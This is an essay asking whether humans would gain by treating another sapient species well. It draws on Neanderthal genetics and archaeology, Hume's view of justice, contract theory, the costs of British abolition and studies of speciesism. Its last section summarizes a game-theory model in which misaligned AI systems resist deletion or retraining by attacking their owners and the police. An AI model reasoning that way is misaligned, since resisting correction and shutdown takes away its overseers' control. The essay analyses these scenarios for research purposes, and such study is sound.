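# Would Treating Another Sapient Species Well Serve Humanity's Own Interest?

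## What is being asked, and why the evidence is indirect

*Homo sapiens* is the only human species alive today, but for much of its history there were others. Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago, and the small *Homo floresiensis* of Indonesia also seems to have survived well after modern humans evolved. People may one day share a world with a second intelligent species again, either by finding one or by making one. Philosophers have mostly asked what humans would owe such beings. A narrower and more selfish question is whether humans would be better off treating them well, and whether treating them badly would damage human societies as mistreating human minorities does.

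A being is sapient if it can reason, plan and understand itself at roughly the human level or above. It is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad. *Moral circle expansion* (Anthis and Paez, 2021) uses "sentient" in the same sense. A hen is probably sentient but certainly not sapient. A being has moral status if it counts morally for its own sake, so that someone can wrong it and not merely damage its owner's property. A prudential reason is based on the agent's own interest, which here means the interest of humans. A slave-owner who feeds his slaves so that they can work has a prudential reason to feed them, even if he denies that they have moral status.

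Speciesism means giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species. Some definitions add that this weighting is unjustified, but Hopster (2019) objects in *The Speciesism Debate* that whether it is justified is the point in dispute. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made the term famous, regards speciesism as a prejudice on a par with racism. Shelly Kagan, also a philosopher, replies that the intuition that human pain counts for more may be no less justified than Singer's intuition that sentience is what matters. We can address the prudential question without settling this dispute, since even a convinced speciesist may have selfish reasons to treat another species well.

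It is not obvious what treating another sapient species well would involve. In *Living With Other Hominids*, the philosopher Neil Levy asks what would follow if Neanderthals, *Homo floresiensis* or the South African *Homo naledi* had survived to the present. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that they would have their own culture but somewhat weaker intellects than ours. Singer's principle that like interests deserve equal weight doesn't settle much here, because equal consideration does not always require equal treatment. Self-aware beings have an interest in governing themselves, and so in voting, but these hominids might not understand the issues on the ballot. Levy considers letting them elect special officials to look after them, but concedes that they would then know they were less free than their neighbours. He thinks every option would have serious moral drawbacks. Whether treating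 them well would serve humanity's own interest also depends on the policy chosen, since leaving a valley alone would burden humans far less than granting full citizenship with schools and pensions.

### Four claims

Suppose that surveyors find two thousand Neanderthals living in a high valley. Four claims about what comes next are easy to run together:

1. Self-interest will in fact decide how humans treat them.
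2. Treating them well would serve human interests.
3. Mistreating them would harm human society.
4. That harm would resemble the harm that societies suffer when they mistreat minorities.

Any one of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose the valley sits on copper. A mining company wants it, the government wants the tax revenue, and soldiers move the Neanderthals to poor land elsewhere. Self-interest has decided the matter, so the first claim is true. The other three could all be false if the mine is profitable, nobody outside the valley suffers, and the history of minorities is a bad guide to this case.

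Suppose instead that there is no copper, but the Neanderthals know about local plants that could lead chemists to a valuable drug. Treating them well would benefit humans. But widespread religious revulsion leads humans to mistreat them, against everyone's interest, and the Neanderthals flee into the mountains. Humans miss the chance to develop the drug but are as well off as they were before discovering the Neanderthals. Whether the mistreatment harmed humans depends on the baseline. Claim 3 has to compare mistreatment with never having met the Neanderthals, or it only repeats claim 2.

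In a hypothetical case for claim 3 alone, the same revulsion puts the Neanderthals in crowded camps, where a virus adapted to their bodies spreads to the guards and then to the cities. This serious harm has no close match in the history of minorities. Yet schools and hospitals for the valley might still have cost humans more than they returned, and the cheapest policy was to stay away.

Claim 4 concerns a harm that claim 3 may deny, so it works best as a conditional: if mistreatment harms humans, it does so in the ways that mistreating a minority does. Officials who learn to evict Neanderthals without a hearing might become more willing to evict humans, but if only a handful of officials in one valley are involved, the wider society could be unaffected. Meanwhile, a court acting from conscience rather than interest could stop the evictions and order the state to maintain a reserve that never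 earns back its cost.

Dawkins (1993), in *Gaps in the Mind*, offers a reason to expect the fourth claim to hold. He imagines that a single *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early relative of humans, has survived in the Budongo Forest of Uganda, and predicts that racism "would blur with speciesism". On this view, people would treat the border between species as another border between races. Dawkins presents this as a thought experiment, without data, to criticize the habit of basing a moral line on the accident that the intermediate forms between humans and chimpanzees died out.

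The claims are independent, so evidence for one is not evidence for another. Proof that cruelty makes a society more callous would not show that people will refrain from it, and people sometimes give up a profitable cruelty for other reasons. Anthis and Paez cite the British slave trade, which Parliament outlawed in 1807. According to the history they rely on, the trade was highly profitable in the years before abolition, and a movement with moral aims did the most to end it. If that is right, the first claim fails in at least one large case.

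### Whose interest, and when

"Humanity's interest" covers people who want different things. In the valley with the copper, the mine's owners gain from an eviction. Human miners gain too, unless the company hires Neanderthals at half the wage, in which case the owners gain more and the miners lose. Taxpayers pay for the guards. People not yet born inherit the exhausted mine and whatever laws and habits the eviction left behind. Anthis and Paez would give these later generations great weight, arguing that most individuals who will ever live may live in the future.

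Mistreatment can benefit those responsible at first and harm them later. An eviction, for example, can be profitable after five years but a net loss after fifty if the descendants of the evicted win compensation or take up arms. A claim that mistreatment is beneficial or harmful therefore means little unless it specifies who gains or loses, and by when.

### How mistreatment could come back on humans

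Mistreatment could harm humans most directly by provoking resistance. Mistreated Neanderthals could sabotage the mine, ambush convoys or ally themselves with a hostile state, and humans would suffer the damage and need guards. This depends on the victims having some power.

In the second route, which needs no violence, humans lose what the other species would have given willingly, such as trade, skilled work and knowledge of plants. Frightened victims hide what they know, and forced labour needs supervision. The size of the loss depends on how much the victims had to offer and whether humans could have taken it by force anyway.

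The third route is that mistreatment changes the society that practices it. To run the camps, a state has to write laws that deny some thinking beings the protection of the courts, train people to enforce those laws, and teach the public not to mind. The same laws, enforcers and public indifference may then harm humans too. Researchers call it a spillover when the way people treat one group changes how they treat another.

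Only this third route can give humans a selfish reason for restraint toward a species that is too weak to fight and has nothing to sell. David Hume imagined almost exactly that species in the eighteenth century. The third route is also the hardest to demonstrate. Anthis and Paez argue for its hopeful counterpart, that concern for one excluded group makes concern for others more likely, and they point out that William Wilberforce campaigned against slavery and also helped to found the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals. Although they want the moral circle to grow, they acknowledge that economic growth or some other outside cause could be raising concern for every group at once, without concern for one group increasing concern for another. Similarly, two kinds of cruelty can rise together in a poor or war-torn country without either causing the other.

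### The one real case

Modern humans once lived beside another species of roughly this kind, the Neanderthals. *Neandertal Demise* (2014), a review of the archaeology, found no inferiority in their tools or behaviour large enough to explain their disappearance, so it is reasonable to count them as sapient. The two species interbred, and Neanderthal DNA makes up 2–3% of the genomes of all people of non-African descent (Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter, *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*, 2021). *Hypothesis: A modern human range expansion ~300,000 years ago explains Neandertal origins* (2026) reviews evidence that Neanderthals had already drawn about 5% of their ancestry from the modern human lineage through earlier interbreeding, perhaps 200,000 to 300,000 years ago.

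The later contact looks one-sided. Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues (2026), in *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe*, count 16 Neanderthals from the last 50,000 years with usable nuclear DNA, none of whom had a recent modern human ancestor. Geneticists have also read the genomes of 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago. All 13 had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to ten generations back. Mixed children may have grown up mainly in modern human groups, which would be evidence of how the two species lived together. But unequal numbers, choice of mates or poorer survival of some mixed children would produce the same pattern. So would local mixing that never reached the rest of a widespread Neanderthal population.

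*Interbreeding between Neanderthals and modern humans was strongly sex biased* (Platt and colleagues, 2026) examined the modern human DNA that Neanderthals carried. Every child receives an X chromosome from its mother, but only daughters receive one from their father, so a surplus of modern human DNA on the X suggests that more of the mothers than the fathers were modern humans. The paper found a relative excess of 62% and concluded that the pairs were mostly Neanderthal men and modern human women. In its models, a preference for certain mates explains this more simply than migration does. The reason for such a preference is unclear, as Scientific American noted in its report on the finding. Courtship, the exchange of brides between allied bands, and abduction would all leave the same trace in a genome. Geneticists also cannot tell how long the two species mixed. Iasi and colleagues show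 that DNA reveals the duration only when the mixing is very recent.

Skeletal evidence of violence is also ambiguous. *Evidence for funerary behaviour and lethal trauma in a new Neanderthal individual* (Pomeroy, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraqi Kurdistan, about 70,000 to 75,000 years old, with a round hole some 15 millimetres wide through the left shoulder blade. A wooden spear probably entered from the front and went through the chest. It may have been an attack or a hunting accident. A later Neanderthal from the same cave, Shanidar 3, has a stab wound in the ribs that some researchers have suspected came from a modern human's weapon. The main objection, reported in *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* (2025), is that many scholars date the death to before modern humans had returned to the region.

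The remains from the cave of Goyet in Belgium are more disturbing. Cosnefroy, Crevecoeur and colleagues (2025), in *Highly selective cannibalism in the Late Pleistocene of Northern Europe*, identify at least six butchered Neanderthals there: four women or adolescent girls, a child and a newborn. Their bone chemistry marks them as outsiders to the area. When the team drew six individuals at random from several model populations, 10,000 times, fewer than 2% of draws produced that combination, so somebody had probably selected the victims. Rougier and colleagues (2016), in *Neandertal cannibalism and Neandertal bones used as tools in Northern Europe*, thought the butchers were most likely other Neanderthals, since no modern humans were known to have been in the region at the time. That argument is weaker now that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues have put modern humans in northwestern Europe from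 around 47,000 years ago, before the Goyet deaths, although they also cite dated bone tools which suggest that the two species never overlapped in Belgium itself.

Specialists also disagree about why the Neanderthals vanished. Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021), in *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, asked 216 researchers to score possible causes from 0 to 6. Small population size came first, at 4.44. Demographic causes as a group averaged 3.41, environmental ones 3.08 and competition with modern humans 2.40, with opinion deeply divided on the last two. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues have since sequenced genomes that count against one demographic explanation, because harmful mutations did not build up in the late Neanderthals. Small population size remains a possible cause. But a population can be small because newcomers have taken the best hunting grounds, and for this sort of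 reason the philosophers Currie and Meneganzin argue that demography is not an alternative to competition or climate as an explanation. Direct confrontations remain unsubstantiated, according to *Climate change in Europe between 90 and 50 kyr BP* (2025), though the mere presence of *Homo sapiens* may have been enough. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* (2025) models a gentler possibility, in which repeated small immigrations of modern humans gradually absorbed the Neanderthals.

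If archaeologists proved that some bands of modern humans massacred Neanderthals, they would know how those bands behaved, but not how the killing affected the killers' own society. To learn that, they would need to compare the killers with modern humans who treated Neanderthals kindly, and they have no such group to study.

### What can stand in for a second species

All the other evidence comes from proxy cases, which stand in for a case researchers cannot study. No living proxy involves both a mind that is clearly of the human kind and a real boundary between species.

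Human minorities are the closest comparison in terms of mental abilities. They can revolt, withhold their skills, sue and leave testimony, so all three routes of harm are open, and historians can look for them in centuries of records. But minorities belong to the same species as the majority. Genetic differences between human groups are tiny compared with those within them, and Levy thinks this makes the ethics of human groups easier in one central way, because the groups are equal in every respect that matters. A society that treats a minority as inferior is therefore factually wrong. With another species, some of the supposed differences might be real, and they might favor either species. This is one of several objections to the comparison.

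Animals belong to other species, people own and kill them in very large numbers, and many of them are sentient. But they cannot organise a revolt or refuse a contract, so studying them can only address the third route, which is whether people who are cruel to animals, or who work at killing them, become more dangerous to other people. Even a clear answer might not apply to another sapient species, because people may find it easier to separate what they do to a pig from the rest of their lives than what they do to a being that begs them in words to stop.

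Machines resemble a species that humans have made. Some can converse, and an experimenter can randomly assign people to treat one rudely or politely, which would be unethical to do with a human minority. But whether any machine feels anything is in dispute, and a volunteer who is sure that it feels nothing may not be practising cruelty when he insults it. The experiments also tend to be short, while a society that subjugated another species would do so for generations.

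## Does another species' treatment depend on its power and on human self-interest?

The example of a weak species with nothing to sell comes from *Of Justice*, the third section of the Scottish philosopher David Hume's *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). Hume imagines rational creatures who live among humans but are so inferior "both of body and mind" that they can never resist or make humans feel their resentment. He concludes that humans would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but would not owe them justice. The creatures could own nothing and would have to hand over whatever humans wanted immediately.

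Hume is making a claim about what justice requires. One can accept this claim and still doubt that people actually treat the weak as their own interest dictates, which is a question for historians and psychologists.

### Hume's argument

The reasoning runs in five steps:

1. Rules of justice, by which Hume mostly means rules about property and promises, get all their merit from being useful to society.
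2. Where such rules would be useless, they bind nobody.
3. Between two groups, the rules are useful only if each group can make trouble for the other.
4. The imagined creatures can never make trouble for humans.
5. Rules of justice between humans and the creatures would therefore be useless, and do not bind humans.

Hume gives examples to support the idea that useless rules do not bind. Nobody owns the air, because nobody runs short of it. Survivors of a shipwreck may grab whatever will keep them afloat without asking whose it was. A good man who ends up among ruffians may arm himself with any sword within reach, whoever owns it.

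These examples differ from the case of the weak creatures because property in air would be useless to everyone, while property rights for the creatures would be useless only to their masters and extremely useful to the creatures themselves. Hume answers that dealings between such unequal parties do not amount to a society, which "supposes a degree of equality", so the creatures' benefit is no part of the public benefit. A critic can fairly ask why membership in society should require the power to hurt others.

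Hume's conclusion also depends on the assumption, which he does not argue for, that cruelty to the creatures would not lead to cruelty to humans. He says that no inconvenience ever results from using a power so firmly established, but he seems to have in mind only the inconvenience that the creatures themselves could cause. If guards who grew used to beating the creatures went on to beat humans too, rules protecting the creatures would be useful by Hume's own test.

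Hume also assumes that humans can take everything the creatures have. Humans could take their land and copper, but even a physically weak creature can resist by keeping its knowledge to itself. Later in the same section, he describes how justice spreads from families to whole societies, and then between societies, as people find that they benefit from dealing with one another. So even on his account, justice could come to protect a species that has something to offer, without that species ever threatening anyone.

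### Animals, American Indians and women

Hume applies the idea to three real groups. He says humans are "plainly" in this position toward animals. He is more careful about American Indians, writing that the superiority of "civilized Europeans" over "barbarous Indians" had "tempted us to imagine ourselves" in the same position, and that Europeans had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. His wording implies that they were wrong. He says many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, and men acting together had the strength to keep them there, but women commonly broke up this alliance by winning over individual men.

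Scholars disagree about which of these groups Hume had most in mind. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks the passage is really about men and women. Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* had listed only moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness as conditions of justice. It had also discussed the special duties of chastity that society imposed on women. Baier suggests that this discussion led Hume to wonder whether women had any real part in making the rules, and so to add rough equality of power as a further condition. Simon Hope, another Hume scholar, puts more weight on the word "species" and concludes that Hume did not think such a gulf could exist between groups of humans. On Hope's reading, the argument would never have excused the treatment of American Indians, but it would apply to Neanderthals if they were weak enough.

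The political philosopher Brian Barry pointed out that a species with much more advanced technology could have as much power over humans as humans have over Hume's creatures. A human who accepts the argument could not then call that species' treatment of humans unjust, and could only ask for kindness.

### How much gentle usage protects

Defenders of Hume usually reply that he thought morality covers the weak even though justice does not. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, doubts that this protects them enough. Hume thought that people can feel for any suffering creature but act mostly for those close to them, and he did not consider it a vice to fail to help others. Kindness also leaves the inequality in place, and the strong owe the weak nothing when their interests collide. In the valley with the copper, kind humans would move the Neanderthals carefully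 and give them blankets and medical care, but would still take the copper.

The stronger party also decides what counts as kind. Zagorac borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Ridge, in which space travellers meet rational beings whose planet faces ecological collapse. The beings fully understand the danger but refuse to leave. The travellers, who mean well and have better technology, move them to another planet by force. Rules of justice might have given the beings a right to refuse.

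### Justice as a bargain

Contractarians explain justice as an agreement that every party has reason to accept. David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) presents one of the strictest versions, in which moral rules are restraints that rational people would accept because each person does better when everyone accepts them than when nobody does. Suppose seizing the valley's copper would cost humans 10 million dollars and a fair lease would cost 30 million. If the Neanderthals cannot resist and have nothing else to offer, the lease would cost humans 20 million more than seizure, and they have no reason to sign it. Gauthier accepts that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside such a morality.

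In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls adopted Hume's conditions as the "circumstances of justice": moderate scarcity, conflicting aims, and people similar enough in their powers that none can dominate the rest. But he imagines people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own talents or social position, so no one can bargain from strength. He also gives equal justice to every being capable of having a plan of life and a sense of justice. Neanderthals in a high valley might well have both capacities. They would then have a claim to justice under Rawls's theory, even though their situation would not fit his description of the conditions under which justice is needed.

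Allen Buchanan attacked the whole approach in a 1990 article that contrasts "justice as reciprocity" with "subject-centered justice". Under the first, only those who can contribute to cooperation have rights, while under the second, rights depend on what an individual is like, such as whether it can reason or suffer. Buchanan objects that the ability to contribute depends partly on how other people have organized the work. A Neanderthal who cannot read would be useless in an office but perhaps excellent at tracking deer. If humans choose an economy based on office work and then deny him rights because he cannot contribute to it, they have excluded him by their own choice, and it seems reasonable to ask whether that choice was just.

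Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), argues that contract theorists confuse the people who make the rules with the people the rules are for. A being that cannot bargain may still have interests that the rules ought to protect. Baier had made a similar point about children, who do not make laws but have rights under the laws that adults agree on.

Contractarians have replied that people who love a disabled relative will insist that he be protected, and that anyone might be disabled by an accident and so has reason to want the same protection. Both replies work less well for another species. Few humans would have Neanderthal relatives, at least until the two species interbred again, and no accident turns a human into a Neanderthal. Another reply is that Buchanan and Nussbaum explain why the weak have rights but give a selfish person no reason to respect them. This does not defend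 Gauthier's view of justice, but it means his critics can be right about what humans owe another species without showing that humans would gain by providing it.

### "Could never"

Hume's argument concerns creatures that "could never, upon the highest provocation", make humans feel their resentment. It requires the inequality to be permanent and humans to know that it is. If the creatures' grandchildren might acquire rifles, then mistreating them carries a risk, and restraint may be worthwhile as insurance. Formal models of conflict are needed to work out how large the risk must be before restraint is in humans' interest.

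People who looked completely subdued have sometimes turned out not to be. The slaves of the French colony of Saint Domingue lived under something close to the absolute command and servile obedience that Hume describes. They rose in revolt, defeated Napoleon's attempt to restore slavery, and founded Haiti in 1804. Blackburn writes in *Gunboat Abolitionism* that the renewed war with France made Haiti a de facto ally of Britain. Zagorac, following Baier, notes that Hume's line between those inside and outside justice can move in this way. Once a group finds a way to make its resentment felt, it can press for a change in the rules.

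The weak can also gain strength from allies among the powerful. Hume thought that women escaped subjection because men did not stay united, and a weak species might likewise find allies among its masters. The abolitionist MP Thomas Buxton used this possibility as a threat in 1832, when he told the House of Commons that if slavery continued, there would be civil war in the colonies and the people of England would side with the slaves. "Could never" is therefore true of a species only if it lacks both weapons and powerful human allies, and will go on lacking them.

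### Interest and the perception of minds

People who judge whether another group is permanently inferior often benefit from deciding that it is. Hume suggests this with the word "tempted", and psychologists have looked for the same temptation in people who eat meat.

Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) gave volunteers either dried beef or dried nuts, then asked for their views on animals in general and on a cow. Those who ate beef gave the cow a lower moral status and felt less obligation to show concern for animals in general. Eating beef only indirectly affected whether they thought the cow had the mental states needed for suffering. In three follow-up studies, Bastian, Loughnan, Haslam and Helena Radke (2012) found that people credited animals they considered suitable as food with weaker minds. Meat-eaters also credited an animal with less mind after a reminder that meat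 involves animal suffering. People who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards denied more of the animal's mind than people who did not, and this denial seemed to relieve their discomfort. Kahane and Caviola (2022) report in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* that meat-eaters who read ethical arguments for vegetarianism became more speciesist than those who read arguments about health.

These experiments measured opinions about a cow over an afternoon, and nobody's livelihood depended on the answers. They show that a fairly small interest can bias people's judgement of another creature's mind. The pressure would presumably be greater if a copper mine were at stake. Unlike a cow, however, a Neanderthal could contradict what people say about it.

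The experiments do not show that self-interest is all that matters. If it were, people could admit that the cow suffers and eat it anyway, with no reason to play down its mind. They seem to need an excuse, and because this one rests on a factual claim, the victims' advocates can use evidence to undermine it.

### Britain and the slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is probably the hardest case for the view that self-interest decides how the strong treat the weak. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and passed an act freeing the colonial slaves in 1833. For decades the navy also hunted other nations' slave ships. In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape (1999) call a policy costly moral action only if its supporters justify it on moral grounds and it harms the acting country's own citizens on balance. They estimate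 that the campaign led to about 5,000 British deaths, mainly from disease, and cost 1.78% of national income a year for sixty years. By comparison, Norway, the most generous development aid donor between 1975 and 1996, gave about 1% of its national product a year.

| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Yearly average, % of national income |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
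| Compensation to planters | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Slaving business given up, along with sales of goods to slavers | 0.55 |
| Smaller sales of British goods in West Africa | 0.17 |
| Smaller sales of British goods in the West Indian colonies | 0.54 |
| Lost trade in carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Dearer sugar for households in Britain | 0.24 |

The rows as printed add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%, so the total is best read as "a little under 2%".

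The historian Alan Lester objects to how people have used this number. Campaigners for a memorial to the navy's West Africa Squadron have presented the whole amount as the squadron's cost, but the patrols, diplomacy and courts together account for 0.05%. Most of the rest is money Britons would have made from slavery and its products. Lester is right that these lost earnings were not part of the squadron's cost. They still matter for testing whether self-interest decides how a group is treated, because giving up a profit goes against self-interest as much as paying a tax does. The larger figure's weakness is that it depends on estimates of what Britain would have earned if it had not acted against slavery.

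Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain sacrificed nothing by ending slavery, because its West Indian colonies had become a bad investment. In his view, they had been in decline since the American War of Independence. They grew more sugar than the protected British market could absorb, and their privileges hindered industrialists who wanted free trade. He wrote that overproduction "demanded" the end of the slave trade in 1807 and emancipation in 1833.

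Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, found the opposite in the trade statistics. Trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century, and the colonies' share of all British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s. Long-term decline began only after Parliament cut off the supply of African labour. Kaufmann and Pape add that in the years before abolition, British ships carried 52% of the slaves crossing the Atlantic and British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar. By 1850, the British share of sugar production had fallen to 15%.

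David Eltis, another historian of the slave trade, went further than Drescher. According to a review of both men's work in The New York Review of Books, he argued that Britain had rich, uncultivated land in Trinidad and Demerara and lacked only the slaves to work it. Between 1807 and emancipation, the slave population of the new sugar colonies fell by about a quarter, while planters in Cuba and Brazil kept buying Africans and took advantage of the growing market.

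Williams's claim of decline has few defenders left. *Slavery and British Industrialisation*, an essay on the revival of his ideas, finds that this part of his thesis has held up worst, though his other claims about the profits of slavery are still disputed. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books objects that Drescher and his supporters had not explained why so many people at the time believed the islands were failing. If members of Parliament believed it in 1807, they may not have realized that the measure they voted for would be very expensive.

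Some evidence suggests that the British public knew abolition would cost it money. In 1789, a group of 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade while saying that they expected its abolition to reduce their exports. But most of Kaufmann and Pape's evidence concerns later decisions. The £20 million that Parliament voted in 1833 to compensate slave-owners shocked contemporaries and implied a 4% rise in taxes for ten years. Duties that protected sugar grown without slaves then cost consumers more than £5 million a year until 1846. The case that Britain knowingly made a sacrifice is therefore stronger for emancipation and the long naval campaign than for the 1807 act.

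Parliament's votes on whether to end the patrols offer a more direct test, because by then the cost was known. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports on a study of these votes by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At their height the patrols took up over 14% of the fleet, and they brought Britain no direct economic benefit. Gwee and Tan found that ideology, meaning principled opposition to the slave trade, was the main factor explaining who voted to keep the patrols.

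### What moved the abolitionists

Even if material interest did not drive abolition, pure concern for Africans may not have either. Kaufmann and Pape point out that most Britons had long thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century, but almost nobody acted against it until the 1780s. The movement's core supporters were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. They saw colonial slavery as part of the same corruption as the aristocracy and the established Church that oppressed them at home. Many also believed that God would punish England as a nation for tolerating slavery.

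Fear of divine punishment is a prudential reason, even if the danger was imaginary. Some Dissenters also believed in a worldly version of this danger, much like the spillover that Hume overlooked. Unitarians argued that corruption in the plantation colonies was beginning to spread to British society and politics. In 1851 the Unitarian Russell Lant Carpenter said of slaveholding America that "either we must endeavor to reform America, or America will corrupt us". So part of the movement thought that mistreating a distant and powerless people would harm the society that did it. Their belief isn't evidence that this was true, but it helps explain why they were willing to pay.

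Politicians had interests of their own. The few abolitionists in Parliament needed votes in 1807 from conservatives, some of whom saw abolition as a way to look responsive to the public without conceding electoral reform. Foreign rivalry may have helped too. Blackburn writes that Parliament expected the United States to end slave imports the following year and did not want the Americans to get the moral credit. Mullen (2021), in *Henry Dundas*, lists humanitarian ideas, economics and the resistance of the enslaved among historians' explanations. Resistance fits Hume's view best, since it makes the victims' power part of the cause. Historians have not settled the matter. In History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026), James Walvin discusses economic factors and Gelien Matthews discusses the revolutionary conduct of the enslaved.

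If interest means wealth and security, as it ordinarily does, Britain acted against its interest for about sixty years, so self-interest does not always decide. One could rescue the claim that it does by counting salvation, party advantage and national prestige as interests, but then it would be hard to imagine any policy that contradicted it. The claim may still be a good rule of thumb. Kaufmann and Pape regard British abolition as the only clear case of such costly moral action in modern history, and they suspect that concern for foreigners alone is almost never strong enough to make a society accept the costs. They expect such action mainly where it is part of a campaign to reform the activists' own country. On this view, the Neanderthals in the valley would do better if their human friends were also afraid for their own courts and churches, rather than moved only by pity.

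### Minds and membership

Abolitionists could also appeal to common humanity. Followers of the Methodist leader John Wesley, for example, insisted that Africans, as children of God, had reason and could be saved. People might reject that appeal for another species, even one that had reason. Kahane and Caviola tested whether ordinary people rank humans above animals because humans have better minds.

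In one study, 103 people read about a virus that would kill 100 individuals unless researchers infected and killed 10 healthy ones to make a vaccine. One group read about chimpanzees, and the other about humans with cognitive impairments so severe that their abilities were below those of chimpanzees. Participants thought it more wrong to sacrifice the humans, even though they rated the chimpanzees' mental capacities higher. A second study, with 203 people, compared puppies with human patients who had permanently lost the capacity for pleasure and pain. Participants were again more reluctant to sacrifice the humans.

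Participants stood to gain nothing in either case, since the victims were sacrificed to save others of their own species. So neither immediate self-interest nor mental ability can explain the difference. Kahane and Caviola think the simplest explanation is that people favour humans for being human, though they allow that people may have learned to care about species membership because doing so served humans as a group. If people do favour humans for being human, proof that Neanderthals can reason would not be enough to win them equal treatment. However, the chimpanzees in the study could not argue their own case, and nobody has run the experiment with an animal that could.

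People do give up something for animals that can never repay them. In another of the studies, 208 Oxford students learned of a plan for painful medical experiments on either 50 infants or 50 young pigs, and could donate part of their £3 payment to a group that opposed it. The students did not know the plan was fictional. On average, they gave 52 pence to protect the infants and 21 pence to protect the pigs. On Hume's account, kindness is the only check on human power, so the fact that students gave anything for the pigs matters more than the gap between the two amounts.

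The preference for humans also seems to grow with age. When researchers asked 224 adults and 249 children aged six to ten whom they would save, 61% of the adults chose one human over 100 dogs, while 71% of the children chose the 100 dogs. About a third of the children chose a single dog over a human. They rated the minds of dogs and humans much as the adults did, so they were not simply overestimating dogs' minds. Kahane and Caviola infer that the strong adult preference forms late, probably in adolescence, and that social influence could change it. What a society taught its children about the other species might then affect how it treated that species as much as the species' strength or usefulness did.

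## Models of conflict, trade and reputation between species

Hume's argument applies only to creatures that will always be too weak to hit back. If each side might be able to destroy the other, a selfish case for peace has to compare what each would gain by fighting and by holding off. The most developed model of this kind is in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which examines whether humans would be safer if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue. The argument requires only that an AI has goals, plans ahead and can anticipate what humans will do, whether or not it can suffer, so most of it would also apply to a well-armed nation of Neanderthals.

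The AIs in the model are "misaligned", meaning they pursue goals their owners do not want. They are also moderately powerful. Humans cannot reliably control them but could defeat them in an all-out fight.

### Why both sides attack

Under current law, an AI system is the property of whoever made it and has neither rights nor duties. If its goals differ from its owner's, the owner gains by deleting or retraining it, since a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less than one whose goals overlap by 80%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist, and to disable the police and soldiers who would side with the owner. Neither side can safely stop at a limited attack, because a weakened opponent may recover and strike back.

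Salib and Goldstein therefore give each side two moves. It can attack, which means trying to destroy the other or permanently disempower it, or it can ignore the other and pursue its own goals. In each cell, the first number is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

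If the AIs expect humans to attack, they get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. If they expect humans to ignore them, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring. Attacking is better either way, and the same holds for humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

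The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. The order depends on the assumptions that a victor gains the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, that striking is better than being struck, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other orders are possible. For example, if war destroyed so much that a lone attacker got only 2,500, neither side would want to attack a peaceful neighbour, and the only danger would be that each might attack for fear that the other was about to. Nobody has measured which order is right.

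The model also treats humanity as a single player, just as models of war usually treat each state as one. In practice, an AI company would collect the benefits of shutting a system down, while anyone who might come to the company's aid would share the risk of retaliation. If the Neanderthals had rifles, the company that wants the copper in their valley would be in the same position.

### Protection from harm

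Threatening AIs with punishment does not help in this model, because they already expect deletion. As an alternative, Salib and Goldstein consider promising not to hurt them, through a law that forbids humans to delete an AI needlessly or change its goals without its consent, but still lets the owner work it around the clock. Under this law, the hostile move for humans is to exploit the AIs, and the peaceful move for AIs is to obey.

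| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The law moves 1,500 from humans to AIs in the bottom left cell. AIs that expect exploitation now prefer obeying, which gives them 1,500, to attacking, which gives them 1,000. Humans still prefer to exploit the AIs, because they get 3,500 from doing so and 3,000 from leaving them alone. This avoids war only as long as humans keep exploiting the AIs. If humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs would do best to attack and get 5,000.

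A small change in the numbers makes even this peace impossible. Suppose a lone attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. Humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would rather ignore the AIs and take 3,000, so no transfer satisfies both sides. The humans' promise of protection is also hard to believe, since humans must give up whatever the AIs gain from it, and the AIs will expect them to withdraw it once they have to give up a lot.

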